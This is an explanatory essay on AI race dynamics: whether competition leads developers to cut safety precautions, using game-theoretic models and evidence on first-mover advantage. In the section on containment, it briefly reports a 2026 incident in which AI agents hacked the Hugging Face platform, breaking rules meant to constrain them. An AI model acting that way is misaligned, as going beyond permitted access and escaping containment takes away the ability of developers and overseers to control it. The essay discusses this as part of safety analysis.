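# Racing to be first in AI: whether it makes developers cut safety corners, and whether calling it a race makes that worse

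## What an AI race is and what it means to cut a safety corner

The phrase "AI race" refers to the competition to build the most capable AI systems, both among a small number of companies and between the United States and China. Critics of this competition often make two claims together. The incentive claim is that a developer who expects a large reward for reaching an AI breakthrough before its rivals has a reason to skip precautions. The language claim is that describing AI development as a race strengthens that incentive. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

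*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a testable version of the incentive claim, that competition can cause AI companies to invest less in responsible development than they otherwise would. An unsafe product is not enough to support this claim, because a company with no rivals might have released it too. Supporting it requires comparing similar developers under different pressure, such as with a close rival and with none, or with a large prize for coming first and a small one, and showing that those under greater pressure take fewer precautions.

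Testing the language claim requires holding the rivals and the rewards fixed and changing only the words, which is hard to do outside a laboratory. People use the word "race" when rivals are close, so race talk and cut corners would probably appear together even if the talk had no effect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that a narrative of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States. Their examples include a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, people are describing a race that at least one supposed competitor has not yet joined, and the language claim would matter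 in just that situation. They argue about where such a race would lead, but do not measure whether the narrative changed anyone's precautions.

### Competition, races and arms races

A lot of competition is not a race. In a price war, for example, no seller wins by being the first to reach the low price. Each seller would rather that everyone kept prices up, but they undercut one another anyway, and customers mostly gain.

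Askell and colleagues take their definition of a technology race from the economics of innovation. Companies compete to develop a technology, and the first to succeed gets the biggest reward, with less for each later finisher. The standard example is a patent race. The law gives one inventor an exclusive right, which ends the contest, so a rival who finishes a month later may get nothing for years of the same work. Patent races help innovation, but they also duplicate effort.

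AI development fits this pattern only loosely. The runner-up usually still has a product to sell, so the contest is "winner takes more". It also has no agreed finishing line. Some people expect one developer to build a system so far ahead that nobody can catch up, but Askell and colleagues call the case for that speculative. They describe an alternative, the perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead with no endpoint. Companies in a perpetual race still benefit from moving fast, as long as being ahead is worth something, the gap between competitors is small and no leader has entrenched itself.

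An arms race is a contest between states for superior armed forces. Like a technology race, it has no finishing line. But states in an arms race compete for relative strength, so one side's gain is almost by definition the other's loss, and a state that falls behind may fear for its survival, where a company would fear for its revenue. Calling AI development an arms race is therefore a stronger claim than calling it a technology race.

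All these races share a feedback that people who write about AI call race dynamics, in which each competitor's speed, or expected speed, gives the others a reason to go faster. A company that believes its rival is weeks from a breakthrough has the same reason to hurry whether or not the belief is true. When companies go faster by spending less on safety, the result is a "race to the bottom". One company cuts its safety spending and moves up in the expected ranking, which moves the others down, so they cut theirs too. In the end, according to Askell and colleagues, all the companies hold roughly the positions they would have held if everyone had been careful, but their systems are riskier.

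### Who is competing

The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two "barely controlled" races, one between the two superpowers and one between around five companies, though he adds that the number of companies might be as low as two or as high as a dozen. The range is understandable, because a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, and what counts as "near" is a matter of judgment. On the American side, most lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

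Companies and governments cut different kinds of corner. A company decides how long to test a model, while a government decides whether testing is required, and it can respond to a foreign rival by repealing a rule or by never writing one. Evidence about companies does not automatically apply to governments, or vice versa.

### The precautions that a developer can cut

The most familiar precaution is to test a new model for whether it behaves as intended and whether it could help somebody do serious harm, and to hold back its release until the results are in. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. They present this as a general pattern and do not document cases.

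Outside evaluation means that people who do not work for the developer examine the model. It includes external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack the model to find its failures. Governments can also do this work. Ferguson describes an order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, which asks some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. If a developer's nearest rival is a month behind, waiting 30 days could use up its lead.

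Two other precautions apply while the model is still inside the company. Containment keeps a model under test from reaching systems outside the test. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them. Security keeps intruders from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Strict security is expensive, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that measures such as air-gapping (cutting computers off from outside networks) and intense surveillance could also discourage talented people from joining a project.

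Another safety measure is the published safety report, often called a system card, in which a developer describes what its tests found. A developer can publish this report late, with little detail, or not at all. Developers may also commit to pausing training or withholding a model if some danger sign appears. In 2018 OpenAI went further and promised that if any safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

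A rival gives a developer a reason to drop these precautions only if they slow it down more than other uses of the same money and staff would. This isn't true of every precaution. For example, a test that catches a fault early may save time, so a developer in a hurry would keep it.

### Why a cut corner needs a baseline

A developer cuts a safety corner when it drops, shortens or weakens a precaution that it had planned or promised, or would take if no rival were close. Suppose a developer releases a new model after testing it for two weeks. Nobody can tell from that alone whether it cut a corner. It did if its own plan called for six weeks and managers shortened the test when a rival announced a launch, if its published policy promised six weeks, or if it would have taken six weeks with no rival close.

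All three baselines have problems in practice. Plans are internal, and outsiders mostly learn of them from leaks, lawsuits and former staff. Promises are public but often vague, and Askell and colleagues point out that an unclear agreement leaves no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. A developer can also rewrite a promise before it restricts what the developer does, and its conduct then complies with the new text. A rewrite that weakens the precaution should itself count as cutting a corner.

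The incentive claim compares a developer's safety effort with what it would be without rivals, a baseline nobody can observe. Askell and colleagues imagine a company that is guaranteed to be first. It would still spend on safety, but only as far as customers, courts and regulators made that worthwhile, so the baseline may fall well short of good practice.

So being unsafe is different from cutting a corner. Grey and Segerie give the example of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in rear-end collisions. By their account, Ford calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall and kept producing the car. They classify this as indifference, separate from race dynamics, which seems right because the calculation they describe doesn't require a competitor. Conversely, a developer with very thorough safety plans can drop a third of them under pressure and still be safer than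 a careless rival that dropped nothing.

A broken plan or promise shows that a developer cut a corner, but not why. The developer may have run out of money or found that a planned test was useless. Such a case supports the claim that racing makes developers cut corners only if competition with a rival was the reason.

### Nash equilibrium and two payoff tables

Whether a developer who sees all this would still cut the corner depends on what it gets from each combination of its own choice and its rival's. Game theory lays these combinations out compactly. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather have company than go to their favourite. Both going to the same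 shop is an equilibrium, whichever shop it is, because a friend who switched would drink alone. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it may not be the only one, and it may not be a good outcome.

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or to race, where "race" means cutting precautions for speed. Two careful developers still compete on everything except safety. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs, where higher is better, and the rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

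| This developer's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing gives a developer the higher payoff in each column, with 4 rather than 3 against a careful rival and 1 rather than 0 against a racing one. Mutual racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each developer gets 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

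The second table is an assurance game.

| This developer's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Here, a developer that expects the other to be careful does better by being careful too (4 against 3), and one that expects the other to race does better by racing (2 against 0). There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both are careful and one in which both race.

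If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, then in the assurance game care is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Care is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above two thirds. If mutual racing were worth only 1, because both developers had come to think it more dangerous, p would only have to be above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is worth 3p and racing is worth 1 + 3p, so racing is better by exactly 1 whatever the value of p.

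*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated game in which the unsafe choice beats the safe one in every round, as in the table above. A single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe players get 2 points each and two safe players get only 1 each. The dilemma comes from risk that builds up over the game. Two players who are always safe can expect a total of 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they do not lose everything. Once the risk of losing everything passes about 13 percent, two players who are always unsafe do worse than two who are always safe.

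Both tables are simpler than any real contest. Developers can be more or less careful, and they meet repeatedly, which gives them chances to build trust and to retaliate. Askell and colleagues therefore think that tables showing a single round tend to be too pessimistic.

Researchers disagree about which table describes AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the answer depends on how bad each state believes a loss of control would be. Public support for a slowdown does not settle the question, because a developer in either table prefers mutual care to mutual racing and so could sincerely want a common slowdown. For example, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called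 in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

The difference between the two games affects whether calling AI development a race can make developers cut more corners. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice at every p, so talk that only changes what developers expect of one another has no effect on their best choice. To have an effect, the talk would have to alter the payoffs, for instance by making second place look worse. In the assurance game, talk that lowers a developer's p from 0.8 to 0.6 is enough to switch its best choice from care to racing, even though the technology, the prize and the danger stay the same.

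## What a developer expects to gain by being first

The payoff tables above assume a value for what a developer gains by racing, but a real developer has to estimate it. The estimate depends on the first-mover incentive, which is the extra value a developer expects from reaching a breakthrough before its rivals rather than after them. This incentive can be small even if the whole AI market is worth a lot. A company that expects to earn a fortune has almost no first-mover incentive if it would earn nearly as much by coming second.

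The supposed rewards for coming first include customers, investment, skilled staff, the chance to set standards, AI that speeds up further AI research, lasting dominance, and keeping all of this from a rival. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and some would require a much longer lead.

### When a shortcut pays

Suppose a developer can skip a precaution and so raise its chance of finishing first by Δp. Finishing first is worth W to it and finishing later is worth L. Skipping the precaution also raises the chance of a disaster by Δr, and a disaster would cost the developer X. The shortcut pays when

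Δp × (W − L) > Δr × X

For example, suppose the winner ends up with a business worth $100 billion and the runner-up with one worth $60 billion. If skipping six weeks of tests would raise a developer's chance of finishing first from 40 to 50 percent, the expected gain is 0.10 × (100 − 60), or $4 billion. Suppose also that the tests would remove all risk of disaster, skipping them creates a 2 percent risk, and a disaster would leave the developer with nothing. A developer that skips the tests can expect a business worth $80 billion on average if no disaster happens, so the risk costs it 0.02 × 80, or $1.6 billion. Skipping the tests is therefore profitable on average, and would be at any added risk below 5 percent.

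If the runner-up's business were worth $90 billion instead, the gain would fall to $1 billion and the cost would rise to $1.9 billion. The developer would then do better to run the tests, even though the shortcut is no more dangerous than before.

X includes only the developer's own losses. If the disaster also did $1 trillion of damage to other people, the total expected cost would be about $21.6 billion, but the developer would still expect to gain by skipping the tests.

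All of these numbers are the developer's own estimates, so a mistaken belief about the prize has the same effect on safety as a true one. If its executives think second place is worth $60 billion when it is really worth $90 billion, they will skip the tests just as they would if they were right. The actual size of the prize still matters, because it determines whether developers are cutting corners for something they could really win.

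### Customers and revenue

Companies near the front of AI development are bringing in a lot of revenue. Anthropic's grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year. But Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

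These figures don't show that it pays to be first. OpenAI had a large head start with ChatGPT, which brought in $1 billion within a year of its launch. Yet Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate, more than the figure OpenAI was giving investors. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic counts the full value of some sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Even so, Anthropic started far behind and has at least nearly caught up, which would be surprising if early customers could not easily leave.

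Research on other markets gives mixed support to the idea that pioneers win. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes how a pioneer can gain by getting ahead technologically, taking scarce resources before others can, and winning customers who would find it hard to switch. It also describes how a pioneer can lose when later entrants copy its work cheaply, wait until it is clear what customers want, or take advantage of a change in technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt.

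*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) traced the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories to see how pioneers did. Earlier studies had found that being first brought large and lasting advantages, but they left out companies that had died and relied on survivors' own accounts of who came first. When failures were counted, 47 percent of pioneers had failed, and the average pioneer held about 10 percent of its market. The companies that led early in a category's growth did much better, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Many of the products were ordinary consumer goods, so the 13-year average is a poor guide to AI. The bias in the earlier studies is more relevant, because people who say that being first is an advantage usually have a surviving pioneer in mind.

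A developer's lead will keep customers only if it lasts until they have built so much around its product that switching would be expensive. For a large business, that could easily take a year or more. Usage fees make up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and customers who pay by use can move some of their work to a better model without waiting for a subscription to end.

### How long leads have lasted

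Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares AI models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Counting Claude 3 Opus, 17 models took the lead from then through June 2026, and Epoch AI found that they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

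This slightly exaggerates how often companies overtake one another. Epoch counts models, and a company's new model sometimes replaces its old one in first place. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 took over for another 98, so the company held first place for more than six months. Epoch also treats any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.55 and 155.85, so close that it is hard to say either was ahead.

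Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit the value of a lead. From January to May 2026, the best of them lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, or six months by a stricter standard for catching up. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. Even so, a leader that expects to charge a premium for a given level of ability probably has only months to do it.

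Short leads reduce the advantage of winning over losing (W − L), because rivals will soon catch up. But they also increase how much a shortcut improves the chance of winning (Δp), because when rivals are only weeks apart, skipping a few weeks of testing can easily change who comes first. A developer with a two-year lead would gain almost nothing from the same shortcut. So developers may still have as much reason to hurry even if turnover at the top makes each win less valuable.

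### Capital, talent and standards

A developer probably needs a shorter lead to attract capital than to gain any other reward, because it only has to look like a winner until investors have paid. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. These expectations can change quickly. Cyprus Mail reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some financial details.

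A developer might rush out a model to impress investors even if it expects to lead for only a month, but investors also fund developers that aren't in the lead. Anthropic plans to raise about $58 billion to $64 billion by selling shares to the public, and a further $26 billion from a group of companies that includes Google, one of its main competitors.

One argument for being first is that the best researchers want to work where the best models are, and that they then build the next ones. The lead might have to last a year or so, because people need time to change jobs and their work takes time to show up in a product. The argument is plausible, but it is more a reason to be among the leaders than to be a few weeks ahead of the others. Researchers could also care more about pay, computing power and whether they trust the management than about which company has the best model this month.

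To set a standard, a developer would need to lead long enough for other companies to build their software around its way of doing things. The advantage could then outlast the lead, because any company that switched would have to rebuild. But with leads of seven weeks, most customers will have seen several leaders before they finish building their software. The talent and standards rewards are both reasonable guesses, but neither has evidence as strong as the revenue figures.

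### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer with the leading model could also use it to help build better AI. If the model makes the developer's researchers more productive, they may finish the next model sooner and pull further ahead. The incentive to be first would then be much larger than current revenue suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they estimate at about 1. The second is how much an AI model's capabilities improve when algorithms become more efficient, which they estimate at about 6.5. The third is how much more research gets done when the models improve,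 and it therefore has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is around 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. When the older model came out, estimates of how much AI helped with engineering work varied and showed no clear benefit. By April 2026, engineers surveyed at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If the benefit started from nothing, a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about that rate. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is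 self-reported.

This is decent evidence that the feedback was not self-sustaining on average over that period, but much weaker evidence about the next year. The 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. The acceleration might also be narrow, with AI becoming very good at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while improving less at most of the work customers pay for.

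If AI progress accelerated, the leader's advantage in capability could grow even if its lead in time stayed the same. Two developers seven weeks apart on the same path would stay seven weeks apart, but more progress would fit into those weeks. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score on Epoch's index rose at about 16 points a year, so a seven-week lead equalled about 2 points. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would equal about 21 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small gaps in technical skill could turn into large gaps in power.

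The leader also has to keep its improvements to itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers and finds that when improvements spread between them, the field can become self-amplifying even if no single developer is. In that case every developer speeds up, and coming first brings a much smaller reward.

### Lasting dominance, and the fear of a rival's victory

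The largest supposed reward is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a short lead can be decisive if it is longer than the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes a few days, a project that is seven weeks ahead could complete it before its nearest rival begins. If it takes several years, a seven-week lead means little, and several projects will probably advance together.

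There are good reasons to doubt that even a very capable AI would give one country this kind of power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen behind in AI. To disarm it, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its weapons at once, using a plan that nobody could test in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. Rendall and colleagues mention that spies might steal the leader's advances before it could use them. Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that one nuclear power could conquer another, but it applies less to a company that comes to dominate an economy. Someone who expects AI to become vastly more capable than people also may not trust any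 list of what it couldn't do.

Nobody has had such an advantage from AI, so the reward is conjecture, but even a small chance of it can have a large effect on the developer's choice. Suppose the developer in the earlier example thinks there is a 1 percent chance that finishing first would bring it a decisive advantage, which it values at $10 trillion. This adds $100 billion to W. The gain from skipping the tests rises from $4 billion to $14 billion, and the added risk of disaster that the developer would accept rises from 5 percent to almost 11 percent.

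Fear of a rival can have an even larger effect. Some developers and governments want to win mainly because they don't trust whoever would win otherwise. For example, Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". For anyone with this motive, winning only delays what they fear unless the lead lasts until the rival gives up or accepts limits.

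This fear lowers L in the formula. This example leaves out the 1 percent chance of dominance and assumes the developer considers its rival's victory worse than its own ruin, equivalent to losing $40 billion. The gap between winning and losing is again $140 billion, so the gain from the shortcut is again $14 billion. But even with the shortcut, the developer now expects an average outcome of only $30 billion, so it has less to lose in a disaster and would accept an added risk of almost 47 percent.

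This holds even if the fear is mistaken. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that a government might attack first if it wrongly believes its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it.

Revenue and investment are well documented, but they go to several companies near the front, and there is little evidence that being a few weeks ahead brings much more of either. Attracting talent and setting standards are plausible rewards, with less evidence behind them. AI does speed up AI research, but probably not yet by enough for the effect to sustain itself, and nobody has shown that it lets one developer keep pulling away. Gaining a decisive strategic advantage and preventing harm from a rival's victory remain conjectural rewards, but they depend most on coming first. A developer that takes them seriously may have a strong reason to cut corners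 on safety even if the documented rewards would not justify it.

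## A simple model of how a prize for being first lowers safety

In a real contest, how much a shortcut raises a developer's chance of finishing first (Δp) depends on what its rivals do. The formula for when a shortcut is worth taking uses a fixed Δp.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out where this leads when all the teams respond to one another. Much of the later mathematical work on AI races builds on this paper. The journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016.

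### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

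A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity is the first-mover incentive as a share of what the winner would lose in a disaster, so despite its name it needn't involve hostility. The developer in the earlier example expected a business worth $100 billion if it came first, $60 billion if it came second and nothing after a disaster, so its enmity was 0.4. If second place had been worth $90 billion, its enmity would have been 0.1. The developer that considered its rival's victory worse than its own ruin had an enmity of 1.4, but Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1.

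The number µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. That is half the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if µ is 2, but only a tenth of it if µ is 10.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If both are totally safe, they score 0.5 and 0.2, and the stronger team wins. But the weaker team could take the lead by lowering its safety to 0.6, which would raise its score to 0.6. The stronger team could then lower its own safety to 0.8 and lead again with 0.7. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium of this contest and suggest that real teams might reach it through small safety cuts like these.

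### What the teams know about one another

In the **no-information** case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is ε × es/µ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and that victory is now riskier by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

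s = µ ÷ (en)

This is the equilibrium if µ is less than en. If µ is en or more, a team doesn't benefit from cutting safety even when everyone is completely safe, so s = 1.

Safety doesn't fall to zero because each cut makes winning less valuable. When a win will probably end in disaster, a team gains little by beating a rival, while another cut adds as much risk of disaster as the earlier ones did.

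With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, safety is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. Each team wins one time in five, just as it would if every team were totally safe, but its average payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

**Private information.** Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its safety in equilibrium is

s = x ÷ (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful, because they will probably win anyway, and a cut mostly adds risk to a victory they would have had. A weak team has less to lose. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so a team at 1.8 chooses 0.9 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2. The stronger team still has the higher score, so the winner takes large risks only when even the best team is weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests a related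 idea, that being behind makes players less careful.

**Public information.** If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is ∆, the lead of the strongest team over the second. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team has to lower its own safety to just below s − ∆. It then wins, with an average payoff of about s − ∆, whereas staying behind would give it (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s − ∆ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means s is greater than ∆/e. The most safety the leader can keep without inviting this is therefore

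s = ∆ ÷ e

or 1 if the lead is at least as large as e. In the example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the lead is 0.3. The leader's safety is then 0.3 if e = 1, and 0.6 if e = 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have, which gives these formulas for the risk of disaster.

| What each team knows | Risk when µ is small | Risk when µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
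| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ ÷ (en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − µn ÷ [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ ÷ [(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ ÷ [e(n + 1)], if µ < e | 1 − µ ÷ [e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ [e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

For µ = 2, the formulas give the following risks.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
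| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The 33 percent is easy to check by hand. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 2 averages 4/3. The winner's safety is half its capability, so it averages 2/3, which leaves an average risk of 1/3.

The useful results here are which way the risk moves and why. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real developers.

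### What raises and lowers the risk

The risk falls as µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, rises, because skipping precautions then gives a team less of an advantage. With two teams, e = 1 and public information, the risk falls from 67 percent at µ = 1 to 42 percent at µ = 2 and 23 percent at µ = 4. When µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gives little advantage.

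**Enmity.** Lower enmity also means lower risk. As enmity, e, falls to 0, the risk disappears with no information and with public information. With private information, some risk remains, about 8 percent for two teams at µ = 2, because teams with a capability below 1 have almost the same score, so a tiny cut in safety can still decide who wins. The effect of enmity is the model's clearest support for the incentive claim, because the difference between winning and losing is the teams' only reason to cut safety. Talk that makes second place look worse would raise e and so lower safety.

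Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies another method, in which developers promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because some of the winner's profits go to causes that the loser also values. Suppose two teams with e = 1 pledge half the prize, and consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formula, the teams' effective enmity falls to 0.625. With µ = 2 and public information, the risk falls from 42 to 28 percent. This only works if the teams believe that the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

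**The number of teams.** With no information, more teams mean more risk once en is greater than µ. Each team is less likely to win, so a cut in safety is less likely to spoil a win the team would have had anyway, but the cut still adds ε/µ to its chance of winning. With public information, more teams make it more likely that the best two are close together. The best team's average lead is µ ÷ (n + 1), which for µ = 2 is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

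The exception is when information is private and µ is large enough. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. For example, at e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent with private information, but raises it from 10 to 22 percent with public information. At µ = 2, adding teams raises the risk with private information too.

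Having more competitors is also dangerous in two newer models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and a larger share goes to speed when the same resources are split among more companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same. If each new lab adds a hazard of its own, the labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

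The most surprising finding is that teams are never safer when they know something about their capabilities than when they know nothing. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if the teams don't know any capabilities and 42 percent if they know both teams' capabilities. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only endanger a win it would have had anyway.

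However, the formulas don't fully support the abstract's claim that danger increases the more the teams know. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, two teams face a risk of 50 percent with no information, 78 percent when each knows only about itself (private information), and 67 percent when each also knows about its rival (public information). Which kind of information is better also depends on how much luck decides the winner, and the original model does not include luck.

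### Does safety always cost speed?

The model subtracts s from each team's score, so it assumes that precautions slow a team down. It can show how far safety would fall if this were true, but it isn't evidence for the assumption. Later writers often assume the same thing. Rendall and colleagues write that it is faster and easier to develop artificial general intelligence without regard for safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common name for this slowdown, describing an "alignment tax" that safety testing imposes on progress.

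One objection is that safety work can make a product better. Customers want a model that does what they ask, and a developer with a record of accidents may lose them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes part of this objection in a model where teams choose each round whether to take precautions. Teams normally share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing. If being found out is likely enough, skipping precautions is a poor way to compete.

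The model assumes that even a developer in a hurry will do all the safety work that pays for itself, so it covers only the precautions that remain. Some of these will cost the developer more than they bring in, because customers have little reason to reward a developer for preventing harm that they would never notice or that would mostly fall on other people.

Some precautions also consist of going slower. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a simple picture of AI safety with two changing levels, the capability a developer has reached and the highest capability it can handle safely. Safety research raises the second level. But if the first is about to pass the second, the developer has to hold back, which can't also help it get ahead.

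The reply is convincing for precautions like these, but the objection still changes the estimated risk. If safety work improved the product enough to make up half the score a team loses by being totally safe, dropping all precautions would add only 0.5 to its score, which has the same effect as doubling µ. For two teams with e = 1 and public information, raising µ from 2 to 4 lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent. So the more safety work improves the product, the weaker the pressure to cut corners, but the pressure disappears only if the remaining loss of score is small enough.

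### One winner and one choice

In the model, the team with the best score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead uses a chance of winning that rises with a team's advantage. When luck matters more, cutting safety does less to ensure a win, so teams usually take fewer risks. The original model therefore probably exaggerates the danger in a field where nobody knows which line of research will succeed.

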